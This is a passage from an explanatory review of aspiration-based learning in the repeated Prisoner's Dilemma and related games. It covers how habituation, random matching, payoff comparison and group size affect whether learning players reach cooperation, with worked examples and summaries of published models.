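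All of this depends on the aspiration level lying between P and R. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2012) compares players with total reactions whose fixed aspirations lie in each of five ranges: below S, between S and P, between P and R, between R and T, and above T. When errors are rare, two players sustain mutual cooperation only if both have aspirations between P and R.

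Natural selection won't necessarily produce such players. If 3P > R + 2S, no player in a population with aspirations between S and P can gain by switching to another range, and these players mostly defect against each other. A population with aspirations between R and T can also keep out win-stay, lose-shift players, because its members earn more against each other than the newcomers earn against them.

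### Hopes that follow payoffs

A learner that adjusts its aspiration level might reach the right range by itself. The usual rule moves the aspiration level part of the way towards the latest payoff:

new *A* = (1 − *h*) × *A* + *h* × payoff

The habituation rate, *h*, is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.1, a player who hoped for 2 and got 3 will hope for 2.1 in the next round.

Habituation helps against a constant defector. A player who starts with an aspiration of 2 gets payoffs of only 0 and 1, so its aspiration falls below 1. From then on it finds a payoff of 1 acceptable and stops cooperating. Habituation also lowers aspirations that are too high for any cooperative partner to satisfy, and it can raise aspirations that are too low.

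But the same adjustment makes players used to whatever payoff they keep getting. If two players cooperate for long enough, their aspirations approach 3 and further cooperation barely reinforces their behavior. If they both defect for long enough, their aspirations approach 1 and the payoff from mutual defection no longer disappoints them enough to make them switch.

Fast habituation is especially damaging. When *h* is at its maximum of 1, a player compares each payoff only with the one before. Suppose two such players have total reactions and have been cooperating, and one defects by mistake. It gets 4 and its partner gets 0, so both defect in the next round and get 1. With fixed aspirations, both would then return to cooperation. But here the player who received 0 is pleased with 1 and continues to defect, while the player who received 4 is disappointed and switches to cooperation. The cooperator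 gets 0 and its partner gets 4, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

The pattern repeats every four rounds and gives each player an average of 1.5 points. A later slip may restore mutual cooperation, but it may also leave the players worse off. Under this rule, any outcome that repeats satisfies both players, because each compares their payoff with an identical one from the previous round. A player can even settle into being exploited, since a payoff of 0 is no worse than the 0 they got last time.

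If habituation is slower, the player who received 0 still has an aspiration level above 1. It therefore finds mutual defection disappointing, and the players return to cooperation together. For two players who are used to getting 3, this works as long as *h* is below two thirds.

Slow habituation can do something more useful, which is to get a pair out of mutual defection after a single mistake. Suppose two players with total reactions have defected for so long that both hope for exactly 1, and *h* is 0.1. One of them then cooperates by mistake:

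| Round | Aspirations before the round | First player | Second player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 and 1.00 | Cooperates by mistake | Defects | 0 and 4 |
| 2 | 0.90 and 1.30 | Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.91 and 1.27 | Defects | Cooperates | 4 and 0 |
| 4 | 1.22 and 1.14 | Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 |
| 5 | 1.20 and 1.13 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 |

The mistake gives the second player an unexpected 4, which raises its aspiration above 1. A payoff of 1 no longer satisfies it, so it tries cooperating, which gives the first player a 4 and raises that player's aspiration too. Both are now dissatisfied with mutual defection, so they switch to cooperation at the same time. Pairs with a fixed aspiration of 0.5 can't escape this way, because 1 still satisfies them however often they get 4.

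Tanabe and Masuda derive the general condition for this escape, (P − S)/(T − P) < (1 − *h*)². This requires *h* to be below about 0.42 for the payoffs of the caps, and below about 0.18 for the payoffs in their simulations (5, 4, 2 and 0). If habituation is faster, cooperating alone in round 3 brings the second player's aspiration back below P, and the player becomes content with mutual defection again.

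In their simulated pairs without errors, players whose aspirations started below P never reached mutual cooperation. Some of these pairs therefore need errors to cooperate at all, even though errors damage cooperation among Macy and Flache's players.

### Aspirations that match long-run payoffs

Before there was a full account of how aspirations move, Bendor and colleagues asked at what levels they could settle. They kept each player's aspiration fixed during learning, but required it to equal the player's long-run average payoff from learning with that aspiration. They call this an equilibrium with consistent aspirations. The idea is that a player who regularly got more or less than it aspired to would eventually change its aspiration.

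Without trembles, this requirement excludes almost nothing. Two players who always defect and hope for 1 get exactly what they hope for. The same is true when one player always defects and hopes for 4 while the other always cooperates and hopes for 0. Bendor and colleagues therefore require aspirations to match average payoffs at a series of ever smaller tremble rates. They also use a weaker version, in which aspirations and average payoffs have to match only in the limit.

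Their results hold for any learning rule that meets certain conditions, and the Bush-Mosteller rule that Macy and Flache use meets them:

- The new tendency depends continuously on the old tendency and on the aspiration level, with no jumps.
- After a satisfying payoff, the probability of the action rises from *q* to at least *q*ᵏ, for some *k* between 0 and 1.
- After a disappointing payoff, the player has some chance of choosing each of the other actions.
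- An action that gains ground because another one disappointed keeps some chance of being the next choice, even if the other action then does well.
- If a player was choosing an action at least as often as the average action, it still has some chance of choosing it in each of the next two rounds.

Win-stay, lose-shift fails the first and last of these because it switches actions as soon as a payoff drops below the aspiration level.

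For fixed aspirations without trembles, they prove that two players who both hope for something between 1 and 3 will eventually cooperate forever. The proof begins by showing that the players always have at least some minimum chance of arriving, within four rounds, at a state where joint cooperation is reasonably likely. Suppose its probability there is *p*. If it happens, its probability in the next round is at least *p*ᵏ, then at least *p* to the power *k*², and so on. The chance that the run never ends is therefore at least

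*p* × *p*ᵏ × *p*^(*k*²) × … = *p*^(1/(1 − *k*))

which is greater than zero, so unlimited attempts are again enough for the players to succeed. For Macy and Flache's players with a learning rate of 0.5 and an aspiration of 2, *k* is 0.75 for mutual cooperation. If each player cooperates with probability 0.9, the formula gives 0.81⁴, or 0.43. The exact figure is 0.44, so the bound is a close one in this case.

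Bendor and colleagues use this result to show that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium with consistent aspirations. Suppose both players aspire to a payoff of 2.99. They would average much less than that if they trembled in every round and almost 3 if they almost never trembled, so some tremble rate in between gives them exactly 2.99. The same argument works for 2.999 and for aspirations still closer to 3, with tremble rates that shrink towards zero.

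Mutual defection can also be an equilibrium, at least in the weaker sense. Two players who aspire to a payoff of 1 can settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, but with rare trembles they defect nearly all the time, for the same reason as players with a fixed aspiration of 0.5. Their average payoff is then about 1, which matches their aspiration. Bendor and colleagues say that under additional restrictions this equilibrium also meets the stronger definition.

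They do rule out most other outcomes. If both players hoped for 2, for example, they would eventually cooperate and get 3, more than they hoped for. The only possible equilibria with equal payoffs are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. An equilibrium with unequal payoffs would have to give one player more than 3 and the other between 1 and 3.

In a later paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) let aspirations adjust after each long block of play, according to the average payoff in that block. They prove that when both players settle on one action each, the outcome is either efficient, meaning neither player could do better without the other doing worse, or a "protected" Nash equilibrium. Roughly, this is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player can hurt the other by deviating. Mutual defection qualifies because a player who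 switches to cooperation only raises the other's payoff. Pairs can reach each of these outcomes from a substantial range of starting aspirations, so a pair that starts with low aspirations may never learn to cooperate.

This is compatible with the five-round escape from mutual defection because the two models differ in when aspirations can change. The escape requires an unexpected payoff of 4 to raise the player's aspiration immediately. If aspirations stay fixed during a block, the player still aspires to 1 after that payoff and has no reason to leave mutual defection.

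### Slow updating and rare shocks

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, model players who repeat their last action if the payoff met their aspiration level. If the payoff fell short, they switch with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. After every round, the aspiration level moves towards the payoff, and it occasionally receives a small random shock. The paper proves that if aspirations move slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run. The result also covers games of coordination and common interest, according to a summary by one of the paper's authors.

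The payoffs of the caps help explain why this happens. Suppose two players are used to mutual defection and a shock raises one player's aspiration from 1 to 1.2. That player now finds 1 slightly disappointing and may try cooperating. Its partner then gets 4, which raises the partner's aspiration too. If both are dissatisfied with 1, they may switch to cooperation in the same round. Each then gets 3, which is far above both aspirations, so they keep cooperating while their aspirations climb. This happens after only some shocks.

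Suppose two players are used to mutual cooperation and a shock raises one player's aspiration from 3 to 3.2. That player may defect, and its partner will probably defect in response. Mutual defection leaves both far below their aspirations, which are still near 3. Because those aspirations fall slowly, the players have many rounds to return to cooperation before they get used to less.

Shocks therefore move pairs from defection to cooperation much more often than the reverse. When shocks are rare, even a modest difference of this kind accumulates, and in the long run the pair spends nearly all its time cooperating. This may take a very long time, however, because a pair used to mutual defection doesn't change until a shock occurs, and rarer shocks mean a longer wait.

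*Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* analyses a variation of this rule for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. It proves that the variation protects an agent from exploitation in any game that a payoff table can describe. This matters because a constant defector might otherwise easily exploit a player that is slow to lower its aspirations. When two agents both use the variation, it also leads them to nearly efficient outcomes, under certain conditions on the game and their initial aspirations.

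*The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1998) studies players with total reactions whose aspirations move. Its two extreme cases are called Yesterday and Faraway. A Yesterday player's aspiration is its payoff from the last round, so its habituation rate is 1. A Faraway player changes its aspiration very slowly. Masuda and Nakamura report that, according to mathematical analysis, mutual cooperation is difficult for Yesterday players, but Faraway players achieve it if T is not too large.

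A large temptation can make cooperation harder to sustain. While one player alternates between cooperation and defection, a partner who keeps defecting gets T and P in turn. If the average of T and P is greater than R, that partner can come to expect more than mutual cooperation provides. The same condition determines whether an occasional defection against win-stay, lose-shift raises the defector's average payoff.

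Posch and colleagues studied two-player, two-action games more generally and concluded that in a large variety of social interactions, rules that use only a player's own payoff can't be enough to reach an efficient outcome. Karandikar and colleagues' theorem doesn't refute this, but it shows that such a rule can be enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma and some other games when the same two players stay paired, adjust their aspirations slowly, and play for a very long time. The disagreement is largely about how often real interactions meet these conditions.

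### How strongly players need to react

The theorems are about extremely slow habituation, extremely rare shocks, or reactions that are total. Masuda and Nakamura used simulations to find out what happens between these extremes. Their players have a stimulus of

*s* = tanh[*β* × (payoff − *A*)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that is 0 when the payoff equals the aspiration level and approaches 1 or −1 as the gap grows. The sensitivity, *β*, sets how quickly it approaches them. When *β* is infinite, reactions are total, and if *h* is also 0 and the aspiration level is between P and R, the player follows win-stay, lose-shift.

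With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and slow habituation, the simulated pairs cooperated in a large share of rounds once *β* was above about 2.7. At that sensitivity, a payoff one point above the aspiration level gives a stimulus of 0.99, so the player becomes almost certain to repeat its action. A gap of a tenth of a point gives a stimulus of only 0.26. The players therefore behave much like win-stay, lose-shift players most of the time, but they respond only weakly to payoffs close to their aspiration level.

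Cooperation was common after only 100 rounds and fairly robust to mistakes, although pairs cooperated less when each player took the wrong action 10% of the time. Some loss is expected, since even win-stay, lose-shift players with a suitable fixed aspiration would cooperate in only 76% of rounds at that error rate.

Masuda and Nakamura also varied the payoffs in a game where cooperating has a cost to the cooperator and gives its partner a larger benefit. The benefit-to-cost ratio that pairs needed for almost complete cooperation hardly changed as *h* rose to about 0.25, so the players could tolerate moderately fast habituation.

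When habituation was very slow, the outcome depended on players' initial aspirations. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, this happened when *h* was below about 0.03. Players who started between P and R cooperated, but those who started elsewhere didn't have time to move into that range. The theorems don't show this effect because they describe what happens after an unlimited number of rounds.

Macy and Flache's weaker stimulus produced far less cooperation in Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, even over 1,000 rounds without errors. Masuda and Nakamura's explanation is that many payoffs leave the player quite uncertain about what to do next, even at the highest possible learning rate.

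This weakness matters more when aspirations move, because players must become nearly certain to cooperate before they get used to the payoff. For example, two of Macy and Flache's players might start with an aspiration of 2, a 0.5 probability of cooperating and a learning rate of 0.5. If they cooperate in every round and their aspirations are fixed, their probability of cooperating approaches 1. If *h* is 0.1 instead, each round of cooperation satisfies them less than the one before, and the probability never rises above about 0.94. Each player therefore has at least a 5% chance of defecting in every round, so the run of cooperation will eventually end.

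The tanh rule also loses its effect as aspirations approach 3, but usually only after it has made cooperation almost certain. With the same starting values and a *β* of 3, five rounds of joint cooperation reduce each player's chance of defecting to less than one in a billion. Players will still make mistakes, but their disappointment afterward is strong enough to return them to cooperation quickly.

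### Other strategies and unequal learners

A player whose aspiration follows its payoffs adapts to its partner, but doesn't always learn to cooperate. Masuda and Nakamura matched a learner with a *β* of 3 and an *h* of 0.3 against several strategies that don't learn, with a 2% error rate. Against a constant defector, the learner rarely cooperated and got about 1 point a round, which is the best any player can do against that strategy. It also rarely cooperated against an unconditional cooperator, and got more than 4.5 of a possible 5 points. Once a player is used to getting 5 points, the 3 points from mutual cooperation fall below its aspiration.

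The learner did less well against Tit for Tat, cooperating in about half the rounds and averaging about 2.5 points, although it could have had 3 by always cooperating. It cooperated much more with a generous version of Tit for Tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives a third of defections. In every case the learner's average aspiration was almost the same as its average payoff, so these learners end up with roughly the consistent aspirations that Bendor and colleagues had assumed.

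Masuda and Nakamura then put 25 learners into a population of 2,560 players with fixed strategies. Each of those players based its next action on what it and its opponent had done in the last round. Everyone played everyone else for 1,000 rounds per generation, and successful players were more likely to have their strategies copied. In the typical runs Masuda and Nakamura present, the learners eventually took over.

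In similar simulations, Tanabe and Masuda found that, under a wide range of conditions, an uncooperative population could evolve mutual cooperation only if aspirations moved. Their players return to their initial tendency and aspiration whenever they start with a new opponent, so they can tell when the opponent has changed. They don't have to recognize anyone during the 200 rounds that follow, but they still have more information than Alf and Beth.

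Most of the results so far concern two players who learn in the same way. When Masuda and Nakamura paired their learner with others who had different sensitivities and habituation rates, it mostly cooperated with those whose values were similar to its own. It cooperated little with partners who reacted weakly, but avoided being exploited.

One player with a steady aspiration can sometimes be enough to return a pair to cooperation. Suppose both players have total reactions, but one always aspires to 2 while the other, a Yesterday player, aspires to its previous payoff. If the steady player defects by mistake while both are cooperating, it gets 4, 1, 0 and 1 over four rounds, and its partner gets 0, 1, 4 and 1. The final 1 is below both players' aspirations, 2 for the steady player and 4 for its partner, so both switch to cooperation. Two Yesterday players would get the same four payoffs, but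 the first would be satisfied with 1 after getting 0, so the cycle would continue.

Being slow to change can also benefit a learner at its partner's expense. Napel (2002) applied Karandikar and colleagues' kind of rule to a small version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or refuses. The players reached efficient outcomes in the limit, and in simulations a player generally got more if it was slow to lower its aspiration and slow to switch after a major disappointment. Mutual cooperation in a symmetrical Prisoner's Dilemma leaves players nothing to bargain over, unlike the ultimatum game, but the result suggests that two learners who settle into an efficient outcome may not benefit equally.

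## A new partner every round

A fixed pair of aspiration learners can recover from a defection because the defector soon faces the defection it provoked. If players change partners every round, someone else faces that defection instead. In large populations, at most half of the learners then tend to end up cooperating if they see only their own payoffs. Players do much better under a rule that also lets them see how their new partner did in its last game.

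### Who meets the reaction

Bendor and colleagues contrast fixed pairs with two kinds of random-matching model. In evolutionary models, two players from a large population play the game once and then return to the population. In many learning models, a player uses one strategy with many partners, then revises it based on all those encounters. In both cases, a strategy's success depends on its average payoff against the population. When one player changes strategy, the other players' averages hardly change, so they don't respond.

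Suppose everyone in a large population is cooperating and Ann defects against Ben. She gets 4, he gets 0, and both become more inclined to defect. If they stayed together, they would soon return to cooperation. But Ann's next partner is Carla, who has only ever received 3 and is still cooperating. If Ann defects again, she gets another 4. Ben's next partner, Dan, is cooperating too. If Ben defects, he gets a 4, which rewards him for defecting, while Dan loses three points and Ann loses nothing.

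Bendor and colleagues conclude that defection becomes the more successful strategy and eventually displaces the others. Cooperation breaks down because people like Ben pass their disappointment on to strangers, but that alone doesn't make defection take over. For that, strategies with higher payoffs also have to spread, as they do under natural selection. An aspiration learner only compares its payoff with the payoff it hopes for, so a population of such learners may end up somewhere between full cooperation and full defection.

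### Win-stay, lose-shift among strangers

The next two worked examples, one for win-stay, lose-shift and one for Macy and Flache's rule, use the payoffs of the caps and an aspiration level of 2. Neither example comes from a published study.

A win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates if its last action matched its partner's. Let *x* be the share of a very large population that cooperates. Two random players both cooperate with probability *x*² and both defect with probability (1 − *x*)², so the share that cooperates in the next round is

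*x*′ = *x*² + (1 − *x*)².

If *x* starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.82, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.51, and settles at one half. In each round, the new distance from one half is twice the square of the old one, so the distance shrinks quickly unless everyone is doing the same thing. A population that starts with only 10% cooperating jumps to 82% in the next round, then falls as before.

Full cooperation is also a steady state, but a single mistake ends it. After Ann's defection, she and Ben both defect in the next round. Each meets a cooperator, who then also starts defecting, so there are four defectors, then eight. In a population of 1,000, about 440 players are defecting ten rounds after the mistake. In a fixed pair, the same mistake disturbs two players for two rounds.

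With an aspiration level of 2, a player's satisfaction depends only on its partner's action. A fixed partner's action depends on what happened between them in the previous round, so the player's satisfaction is indirectly feedback on its own conduct. A stranger's action is unrelated to the player's conduct, so the player is just as likely to abandon cooperation as defection. It therefore cooperates half the time, as it would if it tossed a coin. This would be true even if nine tenths of the population always defected.

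When half the population cooperates, the average payoff is 2 points a round. A lone constant defector among strangers averages 2.5, more than everyone else, because it gets 4 from the half who cooperate and 1 from the rest. With fixed partners, it would also average 2.5 against a win-stay, lose-shift player, but the other pairs would get 3 by cooperating. If successful players had more offspring or more imitators, defection would spread among strangers, as Bendor and colleagues predict.

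In a finite population, chance can bring everyone back to cooperation. *Convergence of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2002) analyses a process in which two connected players meet at each step and update their actions by win-stay, lose-shift. The process always ends with everyone cooperating, but if any two players can meet, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of players. If the players form a ring and meet only their neighbours, the time grows much more slowly, as a polynomial.

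A ring falls between fixed pairs and random matching, which probably explains the difference. Two neighbours on a ring who have just started defecting have a good chance of meeting again soon, whereas two new defectors in a large mixed population will probably both meet cooperators first.

In *Aspiration-based full cooperation in finite systems of players*, Płatkowski (2015) also finds conditions that guarantee full cooperation in a finite, well-mixed population, using an aspiration level that depends on the changing state of the whole population. Full cooperation is therefore possible under random matching, but with win-stay, lose-shift the time needed to reach it soon becomes impractically long as the population grows.

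### Slow and fast learners among strangers

Macy and Flache's players adjust their probability of cooperating gradually, so a single bad encounter may not turn them into defectors. On average, though, slow learners move toward the same probability of cooperating whether they meet strangers or keep a fixed partner, because the calculation that gave 0.366 for a pair depends only on the chance that the partner cooperates, not on whether the partner is new.

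Slow learners in a large population therefore cooperate in about 37% of rounds and, like slow pairs, get less than the 2 points they aspire to. Their aspirations would fall if they weren't fixed. With slow habituation, a similar calculation gives a cooperation rate of one third and an aspiration of about 1.67 points.

A fixed pair can eventually escape this point because the two players' probabilities of cooperating rise together. In a large population, a player whose probability reaches 0.9 will probably meet somebody who is still near 0.37. If the player cooperates, there is about a 63% chance that the partner defects. At a learning rate of 0.5, that one defection halves the player's probability of cooperating.

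Izquierdo and colleagues calculated that two players who each start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating and a learning rate of 0.5 have a 44% chance of locking into cooperation immediately. If twenty such players form ten new pairs every round, immediate lock-in requires all ten pairs to cooperate in every round. The chance of this is 0.44 to the tenth power, or about 0.0003. With forty players, it is about 1 in 14 million.

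If the same twenty players were in ten fixed pairs, about four pairs would, on average, lock into cooperation right away. The other six could try again without disturbing them. Random matching turns these separate attempts into one shared attempt, because a player who has just been exploited takes its lower probability of cooperating to a new partner.

If nobody makes mistakes, twenty players should still lock in eventually, since each attempt has some chance of success. But fast learning loses most of its value as the population grows, because it relies on all the players having a lucky run at the same time, which happens easily with two players but not with a thousand. In a very large population with a learning rate of 0.5, each player's probability of cooperating moves up and down a lot, but the average stays at about 0.36.

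### Aspirations that follow the whole population

Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give everyone in a large population the same aspiration level, which moves with some summary of how the population is doing, such as the average payoff. Players change partners every round, and dissatisfied players switch actions at a rate that increases with their dissatisfaction. They prove that the population settles down in the long run under quite general conditions. If players respond strongly enough, a constant share of them, always less than half, cooperates.

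The payoffs help explain why. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 1 + 2*x*, which is strictly between 1 and 3 when some players cooperate and others defect. Players whose aspiration equals this average are then dissatisfied only if their partner defected. When that happens, a cooperator gets 0 and a defector gets 1, so the cooperator is more dissatisfied and more likely to switch.

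The share of cooperators stays constant only when equal numbers of players switch in each direction, which requires fewer cooperators than defectors. For example, if players switch at a rate proportional to their shortfall, exactly one quarter of them end up cooperating and everyone hopes for 1.5 points.

*Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) uses similar aspirations but keeps the pairs fixed, and every pair ends up cooperating. Its economy has many markets, each with two firms. In the long run, every firm aspires to at least the average profit in the economy, but never to more than each firm would earn if they all colluded. A firm whose profit is below its aspiration experiments, choosing each strategy with at least some minimum probability. Firms don't need to know that they have a competitor.

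Dixon proves that if firms in some markets collude at any point, the share of markets with collusion approaches 100%. Two colluding firms always earn at least the average profit, so they have no reason to change. As collusion spreads, the average rises until firms in the remaining markets earn less than it and start experimenting. A firm that breaks away from collusion may profit at first, but its competitor then earns less than the average, starts searching for something better, and ends the first firm's advantage.

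This result requires that an exploiting firm and its victim don't earn more in total than two colluding firms. Dixon gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6, 2, 1 and 0, where the exploiter and its victim earn 6 in total and two colluding firms earn 4. If dissatisfied firms in this game choose at random, then in the long run only 12.5% of markets are colluding at any one time.

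Together, the two models are fairly good evidence that the fixed pairing matters, since players in both compare themselves with the population's average. But Dixon's firms also stop experimenting once they are satisfied, or experiment so rarely that the total chance of it remains limited. If they kept making occasional mistakes forever, their cooperation would be less complete.

### Testing each action several times

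Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, study a large population of players who choose between cooperation and defection by testing both. From time to time, a player tries each action *k* times, with a new partner each time, and adopts the one with the higher average payoff. Unlike an aspiration learner, this player compares the two actions directly, so it has to keep track of both averages during the test.

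If *k* is 1, cooperation dies out. A player adopts cooperation only if it meets a cooperator when testing cooperation and a defector when testing defection. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, the chance of this is *x*(1 − *x*), which is always less than *x*, so new cooperators never fully replace the old ones.

Two tests of each action are enough to change this. With the payoffs of the caps, defection earns one point more than cooperation against the same partner, or two more over two tests. But a cooperating partner is worth three points more than a defecting one. A player therefore adopts cooperation whenever it meets more cooperators while testing cooperation than while testing defection. When cooperators are rare, the chance of this is about 2*x*, twice their current share, so their share grows. It settles at 28.2% from any starting mix that includes both cooperators and defectors.

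These players cooperate because small samples mislead them, so with enough testing they would all learn to defect. Over four tests, defection has an advantage of four points, and one extra cooperating partner makes up only three of them. A rare cooperator's good luck is then no longer enough for cooperation to spread among defectors. With three tests, the outcome can depend on how players break ties.

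Arigapudi and colleagues prove a more general result about the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, *g*, and the loss from cooperating with a defector, *l*. Both are measured as a fraction of what two players gain by cooperating instead of defecting, so both are 0.5 for the caps. If *g* and *l* are both less than 1/(*k* − 1), the population settles at between 28% and 50% cooperation. It gets near the top of this range only when the dilemma is very mild. For example, players who test each action ten times (*k* = 10) reach 41%, but only if *g* and *l* are both below one ninth.

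The paper compares these predictions with Mengel's 2018 meta-study of 29 experimental sessions in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with strangers. On average, people cooperated 37% of the time. They cooperated less when *l* was higher, but *g* made no difference, which is roughly what the model predicts for two or three tests. Arigapudi and colleagues argue that theories based on random errors or concern for fairness don't explain this pattern as well.

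The fit is looser than it may seem, because the model predicts no cooperation in many of the experimental sessions. For two or three tests, it predicts between 24% and 33% cooperation when *l* is low enough, and none when *l* is too high. The median *l* in the experiments was 1, which is the limit for two tests and twice the limit for three. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that the model might do better in experiments where people see only their own payoffs and don't know the rules of the game.

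### Seeing how the partner did

Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, shows that a population of strangers can reach full cooperation if each player uses its new partner's last payoff, earned against somebody else, as its aspiration level. Before each game, a player switches actions if its own last payoff was lower than its partner's. Otherwise it repeats its last action. Posch calls this rule "shift if better".

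With the payoffs of the caps, a player using the rule does the following:

| Own last payoff | Partner last got 4 | Partner last got 3 | Partner last got 1 | Partner last got 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 0 | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

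The partner's last payoff shows what the partner did in that round, because each of the four payoffs can arise in only one way. A partner who got 4 must have defected against a cooperator, and one who got 0 must have cooperated with a defector. The payoff is therefore a simple form of reputation. The player doesn't need to interpret it, since it only checks which of two numbers is larger.

This is enough to direct some of the reaction back at the defector. When Ann exploits Ben and then meets Carla, Carla compares her 3 with Ann's 4, is dissatisfied, and switches to defection, so Ann gets 1. After that, Ann and Carla will each probably meet somebody who got 3, which makes them switch back to cooperation.

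Ben's payoff of 0 makes him switch to defection against Dan, who was cooperating, so Dan becomes the next victim. The disturbance passes from player to player, but it doesn't multiply as it does with win-stay, lose-shift.

Such disturbances disappear when they run into each other. Let *s* be the share of players who got 0 in the last round, which is also the share who got 4. Two partners now choose different actions only if a player who got 3 meets one who got 0, or a player who got 1 meets one who got 4. The share of players who get 0 in the next round is therefore

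*s*′ = *s*(1 − 2*s*),

which falls towards zero, though ever more slowly. Posch proves that the whole population ends up cooperating unless everyone starts out in mutual defection. If half the players cooperate at first, his equations give about 87% cooperation in the tenth round and nearly 99% in the hundredth.

The slow decline matters if players make mistakes, because each mistake can start a new disturbance. Adding one mistake per player per 1,000 rounds to Posch's equations gives roughly 93% cooperation. Any steady rate of mistakes, however small, brings a large population of win-stay, lose-shift players down to about 50% cooperation.

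Posch also adds players who always defect. If they make up more than half the population, everyone else eventually defects too, which protects them from exploitation. Below half, some cooperation survives. A lone constant defector among cooperators alternates between payoffs of 4 and 1, because its high payoff makes the next partner defect and its low payoff makes the one after cooperate. It averages 2.5, while the cooperators get nearly 3.

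The rule is less robust when there are more constant defectors. Solving Posch's equations for a population in which one tenth always defect gives about 65% cooperation among the rest. With the payoffs of the caps, both groups then earn about 2.2 points a round. If successful strategies spread, constant defectors will die out if they start below a tenth of the population and spread to half of it if they start above a tenth. Beyond half, everybody earns 1 point a round, so neither group has an advantage.

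Posch finds this pattern in every Prisoner's Dilemma where T + P is less than 2R. Under the same condition, deliberately defecting against win-stay, lose-shift loses points in a fixed pair. If T + P is greater than 2R, constant defectors can spread from any starting level below half.

Players who copy a more successful partner, instead of just switching, reach cooperation much faster and maintain more of it when some players always defect. Copying requires knowing what the partner did, although in this game players could work that out from the payoff. Under Posch's simpler rule, everyone eventually gets the best payoff that two players can both have, in any symmetric game with two players and two actions. Simulations suggest that with three or more actions, copying still achieves this but switching at random does not.

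All this depends on whose payoff the player looks at. In another version of the model, a player compares its payoff with that of a random member of the population and then plays against somebody else. The share of players who cooperate, *c*, now changes according to

*c*′ = *c*(1 − 2*c*² + 2*c*³),

which always falls. From 0.9, it drops to 0.75, 0.54 and 0.40, and after a hundred rounds it is only about 0.05. Eventually everyone defects.

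The extra information harms these players because it exposes the advantage of defection. A player who got 3 will be dissatisfied if it looks at someone who got 4, but a player who got 4 is never dissatisfied. Among players whose partners defected, one who got 0 is more likely than one who got 1 to look at someone who did better. Cooperators are therefore more likely to switch than defectors. A win-stay, lose-shift player with an aspiration of 2 doesn't have this problem, because it is just as satisfied with 3 as with 4.

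When players look at their current partner instead, their dissatisfaction affects the person who caused it or somebody with a similar recent payoff. Carla's envy of Ann makes her defect against Ann. If she had envied Ann and then played against Dan, her defection would have hurt Dan.

Posch finds it more plausible that players compare themselves with their current partner than with a random member of the population, since people pay more attention to those they deal with. But a stranger's last payoff may be hard to observe, and the model assumes that players see it accurately. A constant defector who could always pretend that its last payoff was 1 would get 4 from every partner whose last payoff was 3.

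## Groups in which one action goes to every partner

Many interactions fall between a fixed pair and a crowd of strangers. For example, suppose five people share a kitchen, and each decides every week whether to clean it. If Ann stops cleaning and Ben responds by stopping too, the other three also get a dirtier kitchen. The same people meet every week, but none of them can respond to one housemate without responding to all of them. As such a group grows, a smaller share of the reaction to a defection falls on the defector.

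### How feedback thins

Suppose each player chooses one action per round, uses it with every partner, and judges the round by its average payoff. With the payoffs of the caps, Ann gains one point by defecting, however many partners she has. A single partner would lose three points, but if she has four, each loses only three quarters of a point, so each is less disappointed and changes less. Each partner's change also matters less to Ann, because it affects only a quarter of her average payoff. Having four partners react instead of one offsets only one of these two effects. If players react in proportion to their losses, the combined reaction changes Ann's payoff by about a quarter as much as it would in a pair.

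Win-stay, lose-shift players may not react to a lone defector. If one player in a cooperating group of five defects, that player gets 4 and the others get 2.25. With an aspiration level of 2, everyone is satisfied, so the defector keeps defecting and the others keep cooperating. With an aspiration level of 2.5, the four cooperators would switch to defection, everyone would get 1, and all five would then return to cooperation together.

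A lone defector disappoints its *k* partners only if their aspiration level is above 3 − 3/*k*. With 99 partners, the level must be between 2.97 and 3. If it is lower, the partners keep cooperating with the defector, but within this range a single mistake by anyone makes the whole group defect. If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, at least one mistake occurs in 2% of rounds in a pair, 5% in a group of five and 63% in a group of a hundred.

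Group size also matters when membership isn't fixed. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2014) models a population that forms groups at random. One player at a time compares its expected payoff with a fixed aspiration level, and is more likely to switch actions the further the payoff falls short.

Du and colleagues study the public goods game, in which each of the *d* players in a group can pay into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by *r* and shared equally among all the players. If *r* is less than *d*, players get back less from their own contribution than they paid, so cooperating means contributing at a loss. Du and colleagues find that no more than half the population cooperates in this game. Low aspirations lead to widespread defection, because defectors are satisfied more often than cooperators. Very high aspirations bring cooperation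 close to one half, but only because nobody is ever satisfied and everyone keeps switching.

In their version of the snowdrift game, a single volunteer secures the benefit for the whole group, and volunteers split the cost. If players respond only weakly to payoffs, most players in a group of *d* volunteer when the benefit is more than (2ᵈ − 1)/*d* times the cost. That is 1.5 times in a pair, 6.2 times in a group of five and about 102 times in a group of ten. The threshold rises because a player's decision matters most when nobody else volunteers, which rarely happens in a large group if the others choose at random.

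Cooperation does better if the group gets nothing until enough members contribute. In a group of ten that needs seven contributors, the same calculation shows that cooperation is the more common action for any *r* above 1, whereas among players who copy more successful players, *r* must be above 3. A high threshold makes it more likely that one player's contribution decides whether everyone gets something.

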